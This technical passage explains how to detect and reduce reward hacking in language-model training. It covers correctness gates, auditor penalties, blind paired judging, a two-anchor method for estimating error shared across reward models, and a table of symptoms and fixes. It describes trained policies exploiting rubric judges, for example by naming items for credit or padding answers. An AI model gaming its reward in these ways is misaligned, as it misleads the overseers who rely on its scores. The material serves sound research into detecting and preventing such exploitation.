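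Scores clustered just above the threshold don't prove reward hacking, because a policy that isn't exploiting the reward model will also stop there if more safety reduces helpfulness. Human labels can help tell the two cases apart. If acceptable outputs are as common just below the threshold as just above it, the gate isn't separating good outputs from bad ones in that range.

It is also useful to measure how much of their reward known good outputs keep after the gate or penalty applies. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) used an auditor model to reduce the reward of suspected exploits. Among high-scoring outputs, genuine responses kept 78–82% of their reward, while exploits kept 5–7%. Making the reduction more severe improved both alignment and usefulness up to a point. Beyond that, hacking kept falling, but the rule also suppressed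 genuine behaviour, so the hacking rate can be low even when a gate is too strict.

### Check quality without the reward

After training, a developer needs measures that the reward did not use, such as exact answers, human ratings, or blind comparisons with the untrained model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges compared pairs of anonymous answers without seeing a rubric. They judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only if the verdict stayed the same.

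One judge may still not be enough. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges differed on whether the extra material was worth the length. A developer has to decide which preference fits the model's purpose.

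Comparing the judge with people also helps. On physicians' labels for medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.62, close to the physicians' own average of 0.65. On complex responses, however, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians.

### Why one stronger judge cannot measure shared error

A developer who trains on an ensemble of reward models may also want to know how much error the models share. The developer can't measure this from how much the models disagree, and comparing their average score with the score of one stronger judge gives a misleading answer.

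Afrin and Shihab call an outside estimate of quality an anchor. Let e be the error of the ensemble's average and η the anchor's error. Subtracting the anchor's score from the ensemble's leaves e − η. If the two errors are independent,

Var(e − η) = Var(e) + Var(η)

The anchor's noise enters every reward model's measured error, so it looks exactly like an error that they all share. With a second anchor whose error is independent of both,

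Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e)

and the noise cancels. In practice, the method has four steps:

1. Sample two answers to each of m prompts from the policy.
2. For each answer, subtract each anchor's score from the ensemble's average.
3. For each anchor, take the difference between the two answers' results. This removes any offset that applies to the whole prompt. Call the differences Δ₁ and Δ₂.
4. Multiply Δ₁ by Δ₂ for each prompt, add up the products, and divide by 2m.

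Afrin and Shihab tested the covariance formula on simulated data with a true error variance of 0.625:

| Variance of each anchor's noise | Estimate from one anchor | Estimate from two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The method depends on independence. Without it, the covariance equals

Var(e) − Cov(e, η₁) − Cov(e, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

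If both anchors overrate long answers by the same amount as the reward models do, that error cancels out and the estimate misses it. If the anchors share an error that the reward models don't have, the estimate is too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

This is difficult with real data. Afrin and Shihab found that two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. They also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance. With 80 pairs of answers to maths problems, the typical estimate was 0.017, but the safety margin added about 0.61, and a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs. At ordinary sample sizes, the method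 is a diagnostic, in which a large two-anchor estimate alongside little disagreement suggests a shared error.

### A faulty rule or missing criteria

A judge that uses the rubric and one that doesn't can rate different models higher, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when training models on medical tasks. The changes in the answers fit their explanation that the rubrics cover too little of what to avoid. Answers met 42.5% of the criteria that required specific content, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of those for correctness and avoiding unwanted content, down from 51.6%. They also made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

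Training with a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality but did not eliminate it. On a seven-point scale, the fall shrank from 2.26 points with the weaker judge to 0.95 with the stronger one in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to the weighted sum, and its edit test helps separate the two explanations. Regrouping alone removed the reward for naming an item, which suggests an aggregation problem. But the needless test clearly lowered the score only when the failure clauses were included, so a missing criterion seems the likelier explanation there.

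After training, a developer can rescore saved answers from the original and trained models under a different aggregation rule. If the original model now scores higher, the old rule was probably the problem. If the trained model still scores higher but blind judges prefer the original, the rubric probably lacks something those judges value.

### Choosing a change

*What Broke & Why* advises gating other rewards on correctness. This also helped in *H²R* (2026), which trained models on maths, where correctness is easy to check. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.65% accuracy with a hard gate on the credit for intermediate steps, 41.30% with a soft gate, and 39.13% with no gate.

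When a policy exploits particular criteria, Yang and colleagues propose removing a random 30–50% of the rubric at each step, with the same criteria removed for every output in a group. On science questions, removing about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the run without removal had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping at the peak would have helped more. Random removal is also risky for an essential safety criterion, which would not be enforced on the steps that leave it out.

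*RAR²* (2026) removes the least reliable criteria if the judge gives unstable verdicts. The cut-off for removal needs tuning. A lenient cut-off removed less than 2% of criteria and improved scores by at most 0.56 points.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item earns credit | Each criterion pays separately | Group related criteria or use one overall judgement |
| Credit survives deletion of the required content | Vague criterion or lenient judge | Reword the criterion and check for evidence |
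| A harmful addition costs nothing under any grouping | Missing criterion | Add a criterion or failure clause |
| Wrong answers earn high totals | Compensation | Gate other rewards on correctness, if the check is accurate |
| Most groups contain only failures | Gate too strict for the current policy | Give partial credit for the gated requirement or postpone those prompts |
| Good outputs often fail the gate | Threshold too high or judge too noisy | Lower the threshold or use a graded penalty |
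| A second judge's score peaks and then falls | Policy exploiting the training judge | Stop at the peak, then improve the judge |
| Reward models agree but two anchors reveal a large error | Shared error | Add a dissimilar reward model or an exact check |
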